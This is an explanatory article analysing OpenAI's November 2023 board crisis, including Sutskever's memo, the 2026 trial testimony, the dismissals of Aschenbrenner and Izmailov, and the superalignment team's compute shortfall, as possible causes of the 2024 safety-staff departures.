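# OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis as a cause of later safety departures

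## The November 2023 crisis and the departures of 2024

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and less than five days later agreed to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, had voted for the removal and then publicly changed his mind. He left OpenAI six months after the crisis, as did Jan Leike, who ran a large safety project with him. Many others who worked on making advanced AI safe also left during 2024. Their reasons are still disputed. The crisis may have broken their trust in the people running the company, or they may have had disagreements with OpenAI about safety that would have led them to leave anyway.

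### The board and the superalignment team

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual or economically valuable work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Building such systems requires many specialised chips to train and test models, and the board concluded that donations would never pay for them. So in 2019 the founders set up a for-profit company under the control of the nonprofit's board. The company offered investors and employees a capped return, at most 100 times the stake for the first round of investors, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). All investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came before their own financial interest.

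*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, by the legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces how OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit business. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company that was the general partner of the for-profit partnership and also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. A majority of the nonprofit's board could therefore direct the whole group and dismiss its chief executive, whatever Microsoft or the staff owned. Microsoft had invested about thirteen billion dollars but had no seat on the board. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose, not to shareholders.

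Altman answered to this board and also sat on it. In November 2023 it had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and neither worked at the company nor held equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The independents held half the seats, so they could outvote Altman only if one of his colleagues joined them, and Sutskever did.

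Sutskever was by then spending most of his research effort on safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by him and Leike, already the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual methods rely on people judging a model's output, and the team assumed these would fail once models were much smarter than their judges. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To get there, the team would use AI to help people assess work too difficult for them to check alone, search models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

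OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then. Later that year, Leike said the team had around twenty people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, ten months after the announcement.

### Sutskever's memo

By the time of the vote, Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He told lawyers so on 1 October 2025, in a deposition (sworn questioning outside the courtroom) for a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another of its founders. For most of that year he made no plans, because removing Altman did not seem feasible while most of the directors were friendly with him. Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, and those friendly with Altman were no longer a majority.

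In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever discussed the matter with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo as Sutskever remembered it, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Most of the incidents in it are small. In one, Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

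Sutskever gave much the same account when he testified on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described this as a year of collecting evidence, which is probably too strong. In the deposition, he said that he had thought about Altman's removal for a year and compiled a document when the directors asked for it. The difference matters a little because compiling the document over a year would have left more time to check it.

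### From removal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas, to a video call and read him a short statement of dismissal. The public announcement by OpenAI (2023) gave one reason. After a review, the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors gave no example. Altman also lost his board seat. The board removed Brockman as chairman but meant to keep him as an employee. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

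Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He later told the court that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was proposing to take in Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees. The company's executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely" no.

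That Saturday or Sunday, the remaining directors also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

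During her two days as interim chief executive, Murati pressed for the return of Altman and Brockman. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her on Sunday 19 November and held the post until 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the week.

On Monday 20 November Sutskever broke his silence. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. He and Murati also signed the letter that had begun to circulate among employees. According to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023), the signatories told the directors that the removal had "undermined our mission and our company", accused them of producing no evidence for their allegations, and called for Altman and Brockman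 to come back. They said they would leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them all of jobs, unless all the current directors, who included Sutskever, resigned.

The number of signatures rose quickly, so sources give different figures. Hetzner and Ivanova, writing on the Monday, reported more than 500 out of about 700 employees. *Wired* later put the share at 95 per cent. Aprill and colleagues repeat that figure but caution that the staff had a financial interest in the company, which was then worth 80 to 90 billion dollars. Safety researchers also signed, but their reasons cannot be inferred from the total.

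The directors gave in on 21 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but was largely absent from work.

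Legally, the board kept its authority throughout. Altman made this point at the trial, where, California Insider reported, he explained that the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their own successors. But on a podcast that came up in his questioning, he had said of the board's power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work."

### The case against Altman, and how far it concerned safety

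A fuller account from the directors under oath reached the public only in May 2026, when Musk's suit was before a jury in Oakland. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner, who testified by video, as saying that there was "no one single cause". She and her colleagues had talked about "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever's decision to confide in her had been a starting point.

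The jury saw McCauley's recorded deposition on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lying, and what OpenAI's own senior managers had been telling the board. She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and a culture in which other people had started to copy his dishonesty. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

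The directors' case has consistently been about candour and control. The announcement of 17 November 2023 cited a lack of candour. On 29 November, a week after she lost her seat, Toner wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied that it was motivated by a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. The testimony of 2026 is similar. This consistency over two and a half years is some evidence that the directors meant what they said, although people who have already given a reason in public seldom volunteer a different one in court.

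Safety figured in the crisis mostly as the reason candour mattered so much. The board's job was to see that a potentially dangerous technology was developed for everyone's benefit, and it depended on the chief executive for its information. McCauley linked the two when she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever also linked them, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", among which he counted the creation of safe AGI.

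One charge in the memo did concern a safety procedure. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was meant to review new models before release. According to the memo, Altman had misled Murati about whether the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go through this review. Sutskever put the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He was complaining that Altman had said something false to a colleague, and he did not address whether the model was dangerous.

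Reports from the week of the crisis gave safety a larger role. Hetzner and Ivanova cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to turn AI into products and how to limit harm to the public. Aprill and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. They also point to a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which described how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. The paper and Altman's reaction to it are often seen as the real origin of the dispute.

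Sutskever's deposition weakens the simple reading that a safety faction acted together against Altman. He found Toner's paper a strange thing for a director to publish, close to "obviously inappropriate", and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. The most senior scientist in such a faction would be unlikely to want another member gone a few weeks before the vote. More likely, the four directors had different worries, some of them about safety, but all believed they could not rely on what Altman told them.

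### How good was the evidence?

In his deposition, Sutskever acknowledged weaknesses in his case. He said the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience "in board matters". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did its stories about Altman's earlier career. These included an account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run. Murati had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

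Sutskever did not withdraw the charges. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about the review, he said no. Better evidence on this one point has since come from Murati, whose sworn account the jury heard in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "No." Unlike Sutskever, Murati could testify first-hand about what Altman told her. Much of the rest of the memo still relies on what one executive told another.

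Altman disputes this account. He told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him referring to "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The witnesses on the other side had interests too. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned, and Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear their evidence. Sutskever, by contrast, told the court that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about seven billion dollars, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had no obvious interest in giving testimony that damaged its chief executive.

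Musk had argued that Altman and Brockman abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders, and he wanted both of them removed and 150 billion dollars paid to the nonprofit. Fortune reported on 18 May 2026 that the jury had ruled against him. According to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, and the judge then dismissed the case. The jurors made no finding about whether Altman had lied to his board, so the verdict does not settle who was right, and the sworn testimony remains contested.

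### Who left in 2024

The table lists the better-known departures in 2024 among people who worked on safety, alignment or preparation for AGI. Some dates are the day the departure was announced and others are the person's last day at work, so a difference of a few days between two entries means little.

| Name | Role at OpenAI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Researcher, superalignment team | 15 February |
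| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, superalignment team | April (dismissed) |
| Pavel Izmailov | Researcher, superalignment work | April (dismissed) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher on AI governance | By 18 April |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; co-lead of the superalignment team | 14 May |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment; co-lead of the superalignment team | 16 May |
| John Schulman | Co-founder; alignment lead after Leike | August |
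| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | November |
| Rosie Campbell | Member of the AGI Readiness team | End of the year |

OpenAI disbanded Campbell's and Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, during the year. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on alignment, had also left by mid-May, bringing the total to seven exits in the six months after the crisis, most of them from a team of about twenty. Which departures to count is a judgment call. Cullen O'Keefe, for example, left in the same period but worked on policy and law. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov belong in the table because OpenAI lost their safety work, but the company dismissed them, so theories about why people resign can't explain their exits.

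### Two explanations

The **trust explanation** is the claim that safety researchers left mainly because the crisis and its aftermath broke trust between them and OpenAI's leaders. The **substance explanation** is the claim that they left mainly because they disagreed with what OpenAI did, or failed to do, about safety. Both definitions include "mainly" because hardly anyone gives up a well-paid job for one reason. The claims differ only in which reason would have been enough on its own.

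The two explanations also imply different outcomes if the directors had not acted in November 2023 and Altman had stayed in his post. If the trust explanation is right, most of these researchers would still have been at OpenAI at the end of 2024, whereas under the substance explanation most would have left anyway, perhaps some months earlier or later.

A researcher might have the resources she needs and no quarrel with any particular release, but leave because she no longer believes assurances from the top after the board tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive and the directors who voted against him lost their seats. Her exit would fit the trust explanation. A member of the superalignment team might instead leave because the team has too few chips to do its work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20 per cent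 of computing power it had been promised. A resignation over that shortage would fit the substance explanation, unless the crisis itself caused the shortage.

Many real cases will look like neither of these. Suppose a researcher resigns because he no longer trusts OpenAI's leaders to act safely when AGI is near. His stated reason fits both explanations equally well, because it concerns both trust and safety. Campbell told the jury in 2026 that she had worried after Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, a worry about both the aftermath of the crisis and safety. In such cases it helps to ask when the distrust began and what caused it. Distrust that dates from November 2023, or from the way the company treated people afterwards, counts towards the trust explanation. If it dates from an earlier release or a skipped review, it belongs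 with the disagreements about substance.

Sutskever had distrusted Altman for at least a year before he voted to remove him, so his distrust helped to produce the crisis and cannot simply be a result of it. If other safety researchers had lost faith in Altman just as early, the crisis and the departures might both have come from the same older quarrel. The departures following the crisis by six months would then be weak evidence that the crisis caused them.

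## What happened to Sutskever and his close colleagues after Altman returned

Sutskever kept working for Altman long after he began to distrust him, so distrust alone cannot explain why he resigned in May 2024. The crisis seems to have changed his position at OpenAI far more than his opinion of Altman.

### Six months without a clear role

On 29 November 2023, eight days after the directors gave in, Altman sent the staff a message that OpenAI also published. He called Sutskever "a guiding light of the field" and wrote, "I harbor zero ill will towards him." Sutskever would no longer sit on the board, and the two men were still discussing how he could continue his work at the company. Altman also praised the leadership team as "clearly ready to run the company without me" and listed 17 of its members by first name. The list included Mira Murati and Jan Leike but not Sutskever, who was still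 chief scientist. Altman added that there were "many more", so the omission was not a demotion.

Altman had good reason to sound forgiving in November 2023, when he had just won back his job, and he later described the same events more harshly. He told the jury in May 2026 that they had been an "incredible betrayal", "very public" and "very painful", ABC7 News reported. He may have meant both statements, since a person can feel betrayed by a colleague and still want to keep him. But the November 2023 message is better evidence of what Altman wanted the staff to hear than of how he felt about working with Sutskever again.

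The discussions made no visible progress. *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever should jump ship for xAI or Tesla* (Mollman, 2023) cites a Business Insider report from 8 December that Sutskever was in limbo and had become "invisible" at OpenAI. When someone on X suggested that Sutskever should join Tesla, Musk's car company, Musk, who had recruited him to OpenAI in 2015, replied "or xAI", the AI company he had started that year. Sutskever therefore had at least one other place to go less than three weeks after the crisis, but he remained an OpenAI employee for another five months, which suggests that he had not yet decided to leave.

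In January 2024, Altman told Axios at Davos that there was no update on whether Sutskever would return in a senior role. Altman "isn't sure on the exact status" of Sutskever's employment, according to *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024). The article also said Sutskever had resigned after the crisis, but he had resigned only from the board. OpenAI had told the public almost nothing about his job, which may explain the confusion.

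*‘Shockingly painful’* (Brownell, 2024) summarises a March interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in which Altman was warmer about Sutskever. "I really hope we work together for certainly the rest of my career," Altman said, though he would not speak for Sutskever's plans. He also described Sutskever playing with a puppy at a recent dinner party, so the two apparently still met socially. Sutskever's LinkedIn profile still listed him as chief scientist. Altman had regained his board seat by then, but nobody had announced anything about Sutskever's future since November.

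Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, reportedly took over Sutskever's responsibilities after the crisis, and Sutskever had not been seen in the office since, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024). Pachocki formally became chief scientist when Sutskever left. In his memo to the directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya" and of undermining him, so he evidently felt some tension over the two men's positions before the crisis. On 29 November, Altman thanked Pachocki and other researchers for rejoining the company.

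### Whether he still led the superalignment team

Some journalists reported that Sutskever kept leading the superalignment team remotely, alongside Leike, during these months. But people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, had no access to what the team was doing, and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving (23 November).

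Kahn's version is probably right. His sources knew the team's work, and a team of about twenty-five people would notice whether one of its two leaders was leading it. They were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or equity, but they had no obvious reason to invent this detail. One of them disagreed with the others about when the team's shortage of computing power began, but Kahn reports no such disagreement about Sutskever's absence. Altman also told a reporter in January that he was unsure of Sutskever's employment status, which would be unlikely if Sutskever had been running a research team from home.

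OpenAI's new directors hired a law firm to review the crisis, and the firm interviewed Sutskever. In his October 2025 deposition, he was asked whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the firm's work. He testified that he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge. He was talking about the review and not about his team, but his testimony suggests he was distant from the company's affairs that winter.

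There is slight evidence, however, that Sutskever stayed involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, recalled that Sutskever had supported his promotion with a comment along the lines of "Leopold's amazing", and said the promotion came only a few months before Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024. If that was after November, Sutskever still contributed to at least one personnel decision. But Aschenbrenner gave no exact date, and a comment supporting a promotion doesn't show that Sutskever was leading the team. The reports that he led it remotely may have come from contacts like this, or simply from his keeping the title of co-lead.

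It is much less clear who kept Sutskever away. He may have stayed at home by choice, out of embarrassment or because he was waiting for an acceptable offer. OpenAI may have shut him out, which fits better with the statement that he had no access to the team's research. Or the talks about his role may simply have taken a long time. No source describes a suspension or an order to stay away, so it would be wrong to call his absence a punishment. In each case, the absence began with the crisis and did considerable harm to the team, which lost its most influential advocate.

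### The reasons he gave for leaving

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful to me", which he would describe later. Fortune (2024) reported that he also said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and that he endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki by name. The magazine took this to suggest that he was not leaving over safety.

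Farewell posts are weak evidence at most companies and were weaker still at OpenAI. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it in public. Sutskever held equity when he left, so if the usual terms applied to him, public criticism could have cost him that equity. His praise for Altman's leadership is also hard to reconcile with his memo six months earlier, which urged the directors to dismiss Altman for lying. Two years after the praise, he had not disowned the memo's view. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he told the jury in May 2026 that he had supported the removal because executives at OpenAI were not getting correct information, although he thought his fellow directors had taken poor legal advice.

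Sutskever's sworn explanation deserves more weight. At the deposition, Musk's lawyer asked why he had left. He replied that "ultimately" he had "a big new vision", and "it felt more suitable for a new company." Asked about the purpose of that company, Safe Superintelligence, he said it was to do "a new and different kind of research" and that he had a new idea he wanted to try, but he did not elaborate. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* described the answer as "characteristically understated but telling".

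His explanation is credible as far as it goes. His farewell post had already mentioned an unnamed project, so he did not invent the explanation for the lawsuit seventeen months later. The project was also real. By September 2024 Safe Superintelligence had raised $1 billion, about $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024), and Calcalist put its later value at $32 billion. He was probably not just being discreet to protect his OpenAI shares, because he spent much of the same deposition explaining why he thought the company's chief executive should be dismissed, which was much more damaging than saying he had quit over safety.

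Sutskever's answer is incomplete. "Ultimately" leaves room for earlier reasons, but Musk's lawyer did not ask about them and moved on to the size of Sutskever's shareholding. Sutskever also did not explain why the new vision was more suitable for a new company, when he had spent eight years pursuing his ideas at OpenAI, some of them very expensive. By May 2024 he had no board seat and no working connection with his team, and a colleague was doing his job, so almost any new idea would have looked easier to pursue elsewhere. The new vision and the crisis are therefore compatible explanations of his exit, since he may have left to pursue the vision because the crisis had made that impossible at OpenAI.

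Neither statement includes a complaint about safety. Sutskever clearly cared about the subject. He put the word "safe" in the name of his new company, and at the trial he called the superalignment team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". Leike, who resigned within days of him, publicly complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety. But Sutskever has never said he left for that reason, and the fact that he led a safety team doesn't by itself make his exit evidence for the substance explanation.

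### The attempt to bring him back

In September 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had tried to bring Sutskever back after he resigned. They feared a larger exodus after his resignation and then Leike's, according to Benzinga's summary of the report. Murati and Brockman went to Sutskever's home with letters and cards from employees who wanted him to return. Altman also visited him and, according to Windows Central's summary, expressed disappointment that the company had not found a role for him. Sutskever was considering the offer when Brockman called to withdraw it, saying it had been difficult to find a suitable position for him in the new structure.

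The executives made the offer after Sutskever had resigned, so its withdrawal cannot have been a reason for his resignation, but it may well have determined whether he would compete with OpenAI.

If the account is accurate, it also weakens the simplest version of each explanation. Someone who had left because he could no longer bear to work for Altman, or because he thought OpenAI was handling dangerous technology recklessly, would be unlikely to consider working for Altman again so soon. Sutskever might have hoped to use his colleagues' letters as leverage to return on better terms, which would make his departure look more like a failed negotiation over his place in the company than a break on principle. The account also suggests that the "big new vision" was a little less settled in May 2024 than it sounded in October 2025.

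The reason for the withdrawal is perhaps the most informative detail. On 29 November 2023, Altman wrote that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI. Six months later, the executives were apparently eager to have him back, but Pachocki had his old job and they still could not think of another one for him.

A lawyer for OpenAI partly supported the account in court on 11 May 2026, saying that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since the crisis, although they had tried to repair the relationship, WIRED reported. The remark is not evidence, and it suited OpenAI that day for the jury to see a critical witness as aggrieved, but the company had little to gain from inventing attempts at reconciliation. Sutskever had still had some contact with both men since the crisis. In October 2025 he estimated that he had last spoken to Altman ten months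 or a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier, which would be around July 2024, not long after the reported phone call.

The break with Brockman was personal. Sutskever had officiated at his wedding in 2019, and Brockman said the two had been "joined at the hip" until Sutskever helped to remove Altman. The trust explanation is usually applied to researchers who stopped trusting their leaders, but OpenAI's leaders had at least as much reason to stop trusting Sutskever as he had to stop trusting them.

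The evidence favours the crisis as the main cause of Sutskever's exit. He had put up with his doubts about Altman for at least a year and could presumably have done so for longer. But he could not continue as before once he had tried to dismiss the chief executive and failed, and Moon cites *The New York Times* for the view that staying may have become "untenable". If the directors had left Altman in his post, Sutskever would probably still have been running his team in the summer of 2024, unless his new idea had drawn him away anyway. That can't be ruled out, because nobody outside his company knows what the idea is or when he had it. The trust explanation fits his exit only loosely, because although trust between him and OpenAI's leaders had broken down, he had lost faith in them before the crisis.

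### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

If OpenAI's leaders held the crisis against Sutskever, they might also have held it against people close to him. This suspicion dates from April 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation and could not say what the men had allegedly leaked. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and noted that the dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman rejoined the board in March. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

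The alliance and the date do not establish a motive. Aschenbrenner gave more detail in June, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a document he had written in 2023, a couple of months after the superalignment team was announced, to brainstorm the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said sharing documents this way was normal practice at the time. By his account, when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that absurd, because the team had publicly given itself four years.

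By his account, OpenAI had other grounds too. It told him he had been unforthcoming during the investigation because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent the document to, and it objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy, including his view that AGI would end up as a government project.

By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its main technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him that the warning over the memo was why "this is a firing and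 not a warning".

Two details connect Aschenbrenner's dismissal to the crisis. In the investigation's first conversation, a lawyer asked him whether he and the superalignment team "were loyal to the company" and what he had been doing during the board events. He was also one of the few employees who had refused, despite pressure, to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' confidence, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board.

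His account is specific and partly unflattering to him, but it still calls for caution. He admitted that he had "ruffled some feathers", that he and OpenAI had begun to diverge on important issues, and that the company was under no obligation to keep him. He also said he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. The caution is needed because he was describing his own dismissal and is the main source even for what OpenAI said to him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment. Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, from the same month, introduced the story with the words "at least according to Leopold".

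Aschenbrenner's account, even if accurate, supports a narrower charge than the one people usually draw from it. He said the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. If so, OpenAI would have retaliated against him for taking a security complaint to the board over its executives' heads, a serious matter at a company whose board was supposed to supervise those executives. But it would not have been retaliation for the crisis, because a dispute about protecting the company's models could have ended the same way if nobody had ever tried to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner did not say that OpenAI cited the unsigned letter or his friendship with Sutskever as a reason.

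The lawyer's questions are the best evidence to the contrary. An investigator interested only in a leaked document had no need to ask, some five months after the crisis, what an employee had done during it. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI found the supposed leak only when it searched his files from his whole time at the company, so the leak may not have prompted the inquiry. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI still cared who had been on which side, though it does not establish that this was why he was fired.

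There was evidently no general purge of people who had declined to support Altman's return. Aschenbrenner believed that the two most senior people who had not signed were Leike and the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Altman included Leike in the leadership team in his message of 29 November 2023, and Leike stayed in his post until he resigned the following May. Aschenbrenner was promoted only a few months before he was dismissed. These cases are only rough evidence, however, because the group was tiny and dismissing the head of alignment would have caused far more trouble than dismissing a junior member of his team.

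Much less is public about Izmailov. OpenAI made the same accusation against him. He worked on reasoning and had spent only some time on the safety team, and The Information called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever but did not say the same of Izmailov. If the dismissals were meant to remove Sutskever's supporters, Izmailov was a less obvious choice than Aschenbrenner.

It is well established that OpenAI dismissed the two men and accused them of leaking. The claims about a formal warning and questions about loyalty rest on Aschenbrenner's account, which is credible but unsworn. The inference that OpenAI dismissed either man because of the crisis is fairly weak. Whatever the motive, the dismissals could have damaged trust among the colleagues who stayed. Aschenbrenner said he had discussed his case with a few dozen former colleagues and that they all thought it was insane, though they were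 presumably not a representative sample of the staff.

### Murati and the reported warnings

Murati, the main source for Sutskever's memo, had more to fear from Altman's return than Aschenbrenner did, although she had come to support it. In a public message on 29 November, Altman returned her to her post as chief technology officer, said he would work with her on research and safety, and wrote that "OpenAI would not be OpenAI without her." She resigned ten months later, in September 2024, and Fortune observed that the employees' slogan she had shared during the crisis, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was "aging poorly".

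Murati's own testimony was less friendly. In a video shown at the trial, she said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her remarks should not be read as an account of what happened to her after the crisis, because Sutskever's memo, which he sent before Altman's removal, already had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". That allegation concerned an older conflict and rested largely on what Murati had told him.

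Mira Murati also reportedly received two warnings about her reputation. While she was interim chief executive, according to a person with knowledge of the conversation, Altman warned her that people on his side were "going all out" to dig up damaging material about her and others who had helped to remove him. Altman has said that he does not recall the exchange. After she had left OpenAI and begun building her own AI company, she received a call from Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman. Kushner's firm, Thrive, had been about to make a large investment in OpenAI when the board acted. He praised her leadership, but reportedly added that he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues now saw her as an "enemy". Kushner said through a representative that this account did not "convey full context". Altman said that he had been unaware of the call.

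Altman said only that he did not remember the first conversation, and Kushner did not dispute that he had made the call. But no document or recording of either conversation has been made public, and a remark that sounds like a threat to one person may have been meant as a friendly warning. The first conversation took place during a fight for control of the company, and Altman gave Murati her old job back soon afterwards. The second came after she had resigned, so it can't have contributed to her decision. There is no good evidence that OpenAI forced her out. She has said of what she told the directors, "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it."

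Murati was a senior executive and not a safety researcher, so her treatment is relevant here mainly because it might have shown other employees the consequences of opposing Altman. But both warnings were private, and accounts of them became public long after the departures of 2024. Probably few of the researchers who left that year knew about the first warning, and most of them left before the second.

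## How the superalignment team lost influence and computing power

Murati was also one of the executives who decided how many chips the superalignment team received. The team's shortage of chips is the most concrete way the crisis might have driven researchers out of OpenAI. On this account, Sutskever stopped working after Altman's return, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Executives refused its requests for compute, its research stalled, and its members left. Several of these steps are well supported. The evidence is weakest on how much Sutskever's absence contributed to the refusals, and if it contributed little, the shortage had little to do with the crisis.

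### What OpenAI had promised

The team's whole plan depended on compute. Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the aim was to "turn compute into alignment". The team would need most of that compute later. Leike allowed roughly two years for the research problems and expected engineering to take up most of the remaining time. He admitted that the team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use its compute wisely.

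OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. When it introduced the new team, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it spread the same 20 per cent "over the next four years" and assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", adding that it expected many teams to contribute. The first wording suggests that the compute belonged to Sutskever and Leike's team, while the second leaves room for other teams to use it.

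Leike explained the phrase "secured to date" in two interviews that summer. It covered all the computing power OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. He told Filan that the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train state-of-the-art models. Asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more chips, he said it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less or might have to ask for more.

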